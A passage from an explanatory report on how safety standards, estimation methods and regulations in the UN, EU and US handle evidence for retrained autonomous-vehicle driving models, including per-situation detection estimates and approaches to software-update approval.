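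### What three standards add

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and lets developers choose how to support it. It links the safety case to operation through *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement attached to a claim, with a threshold that casts doubt on the claim if crossed. Flagged failures per 1,000 dark signals would qualify, but miles driven per week would not, because no value of it would contradict a claim about safety. An SPI can also track a precursor to harm, such as how late the cars brake at dark signals, so the operator does not have to wait for a collision to question the claim.

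ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect an unlit lamp. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through varied testing, including on the road. Since nobody can list the unknown scenarios, developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, then monitor the system in the field and respond to what they find. A Good–Turing estimate is one way to quantify part of that risk.

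Under this scheme, a new release can move a scenario from "known and safe" to "unknown and hazardous", as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses. When a system changes every few weeks, the list of known safe scenarios is therefore mainly useful for deciding which tests to repeat.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to machine learning in road vehicles. It includes a clause on measures during operation because the safety argument for a learned component can become outdated when conditions drift away from the training data. The manufacturer therefore needs to keep monitoring the component in the field and reassess the argument before deploying a retrained version.

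None of the three standards specifies how many held-out encounters a retrained model must pass, so two operators could both follow them and demand very different amounts of evidence. The standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Estimating performance by situation during operation

Some researchers want the safety case to change continuously as evidence arrives. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to do this for single components, such as an object detector. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimates are

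uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

success rate = r / (r + s + 2) + a × uncertainty

Here a is the success rate that engineers assume before seeing any data, normally 0.5. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate equals a. As the counts grow, the estimate depends more on the data and less on a.

A car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns an 80% chance to rain and 20% to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To get an overall figure, CUBICS weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs.

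Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations whose true failure rates they had set. The estimates converged on those rates but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. They then applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and counted how many of the people in the validation images it detected.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
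|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The single figure of 65% does not show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues are too lenient in treating fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. Even with only 22 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 44%, so the detector almost certainly does worse there than on a clear day. The main reason for caution is that the 22 people may come from just a few images.

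The evaluation also shows how labelling errors affect the estimates. When the researchers wrongly assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there were so few real observations of foggy dawns to outweigh them.

CUBICS has not yet been tested without labels showing where the people were, which is the test that matters most for a fleet. The BDD100K images came with these labels, but an operator would have to find the people the system missed through outside reports, later sensor readings or human reviewers.

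### Joining proofs to the safety case

Formal verification proves properties of a mathematical model of a system by examining every state the model can reach. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that connects such proofs to the safety case before deployment, during operation and after updates.

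One example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store. If radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for retrieval. Engineers check these rules with two verification tools. When the results from one tool change, software regenerates the matching part of the safety case, but people link the results from the other tool by hand.

The researchers have designed but not built the rest of the framework. During operation, monitors would attach a confidence score to each claim and reopen any claim whose score fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would class each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would then decide which evidence to replace first, based on how critical the claim is and how much the new evidence would cost.

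A robotaxi operator could prove that the planner always stops the car when the perception system reports a dark traffic signal. That proof would still hold after perception was retrained, as long as "dark signal" kept the same meaning in the messages between the two components. Whether perception reports dark signals correctly is a separate claim that needs new tests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for written contracts between components, versioned together with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. Such contracts would help only where the software has separate components, so they may not suit an end-to-end network.

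### Does automatic updating lend false precision?

A confidence score that changes every day can seem better supported than it is. In CUBICS, 1,000 encounters with dark signals reduce the uncertainty to 0.2%. If they all came from one power cut and provide only as much evidence as ten independent encounters, the uncertainty should be 17%.

Old data can also hide a regression. Suppose release 8 handled 9,900 of 10,000 encounters correctly, and release 9, now in service, handled 900 of 1,000. The combined success rate is 98.2%, although release 9 succeeded only 90% of the time. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method never discounts old observations and cannot account for situations that nobody has defined.

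They partly answer the charge of false precision. Their overall estimate for detecting people has the same value as the pooled one but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it takes account of situations with little data. Engineers can also see which situations need more data. This helps with scarce data but does not address dependent data or a change of release.

A simple remedy for the old-data problem is to start new counts for each release or give the old counts a small weight. If each old encounter in the example counts for 1% of a new one, the estimate is 90.8%, close to the true value. The operator still has to justify the weight, and must choose it before seeing the new results.

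Another reply is that people do not maintain safety cases very well either. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found that manual maintenance is costly and error-prone, and that people tend to overestimate how much a change affects. They would automate updates to low-impact claims and leave high-stakes claims to people.

A clearer division between what software and people decide would depend on the direction of the change. Software could weaken or reopen any claim by itself, since a mistake there mainly wastes staff time. Before a claim could be strengthened, or a reopened one closed, a person would have to check that the observations were independent and came from the current release. This would make it less likely that a car is put on the road because of a falsely precise estimate.

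### What to do when the evidence is insufficient

If release 9 had failed its tests, or a trigger had reopened its claim, the operator would have several options.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the ODD | Reduces exposure within hours | Lost trips, and no new recordings of the condition |
| Hold the new release | Keeps a version whose faults are better known | The old version's failures continue |
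| Roll back | Removes a new regression quickly | Old faults return, and the old maps and monitor settings have to be restored too |
| Add human assistance | Brings in a second judgement | Staff, delays, queues during a power cut and wrong answers |
| Retrain again | May remove the cause | Weeks of work, and new tests for every claim about the system |

If the operator narrowed the ODD by suspending service during large power cuts, average exposure would fall from 258 to about 100 dark signals per million intersections. The fleet could then fail at 5% of dark signals and still meet the claim. Release 8 failed at that rate in testing, so the old release would just meet the claim without retraining. However, cars already on the road when the power fails would still have to get off it safely, and passengers would lose the service when other transport may be disrupted too.

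Holding a release may cause more harm than deploying it. In a month with 2,000 dark signals, release 8 would fail about 100 times, while release 9 would fail 28 times at the upper bound of its failure rate. Holding release 9 makes sense if it has a regression elsewhere that outweighs this difference, or if the operator doubts the tests used to calculate the upper bound.

Human assistance can also raise the failure rate. If remote assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time and the car always obeys them, it will fail at 2% of dark signals, above release 9's upper bound of 1.4%.

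Hawkins and Ryan Conmy add that any restriction should appear at the top level of the safety case while it lasts. Otherwise someone may lift it without realising that the claim depended on it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 were not yet in force in early December. There are two sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185, made under a 1958 agreement, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. This fits the January 2027 start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

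Besides the safety case, manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, according to UN News. The draft rules on in-service monitoring require manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and the cars must be able to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the parallel global rules and notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

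According to the UN forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. This suits systems that keep changing, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers could train for it. But the quality of the approval then depends on how well the authority can judge a safety case, including whether the tests behind it are independent.

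Much of the detail on updates is still to come. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists system updates among the working group's future tasks, along with amending or improving the existing provisions on in-service monitoring and the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that final drafts of the planned amendments are due by January 2029. The EU's own regulation for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already specifies the in-use data that manufacturers must report to the approval authorities.

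### UN Regulation 156 on software updates

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, applies to software updates in general, including a new set of learned parameters. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates. Before each one, it must assess whether the change affects any system that an authority has approved, and record the result. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

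The regulation mainly governs how manufacturers control and document updates. It also requires a vehicle to return to its earlier software, or enter a safe state, if an installation fails. This requirement does not apply when a retrained model installs correctly but drives unsafely, for example by passing stopped school buses. The rules on the driving system itself cover driving safety.

Retraining can change a system's behaviour under any condition, so a manufacturer that assesses its updates honestly may have to treat every retraining as a possible change to approved behaviour. Comparing the old and new releases case by case would give it some basis for narrowing the assessment.

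### US law: review after release

In the US, by contrast, manufacturers certify for themselves under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that their vehicles meet federal standards, and they don't need NHTSA's permission to deploy a retrained driving model. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and remedy it free of charge. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance, but it can later investigate whether the remedy was adequate and, after a hearing, order further action. The recall query into Waymo's school bus repair is one such investigation. States also have their own powers, which allowed California to bar Waymo from its freeways.

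This system lets an operator correct a dangerous fault in days, without waiting for an official to study the new version. But the first independent check may come after the public has been exposed to the failure. The regulator also depends on learning about failures. NHTSA requires companies to report certain incidents involving automated driving, and in 2026 it asked to renew this requirement for three years with lighter reporting duties. NHTSA says the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information, but they may also leave the agency with fewer reports of minor incidents that could help it spot a regression early.

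The United States takes part in the 1998 UN treaty, under which the forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give reasons if it decides it cannot. The UN vote therefore did not require American robotaxi companies to submit a safety case.

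### Approving a retraining plan in advance

Under a 2022 US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. For devices that use AI, the FDA's guidance is that the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and how updates reach users. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the retrained version without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs the usual review.

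A similar plan for robotaxis might let an operator retrain on dark signals if the new release passes tests on held-out encounters, stays within a limit on negative flips and goes first to a small part of the fleet. The regulator would review the method once and could then audit the records. The operator would have to commit to its pass marks before seeing the results.

The approach fits a narrow device better than a driving system. A program that looks for one disease in one type of scan has a limited set of outputs, and its developers can often compare them with a confirmed diagnosis. Retraining a driving model can have side effects in any condition, and these are the main risk, so a useful plan would have to cover tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change.
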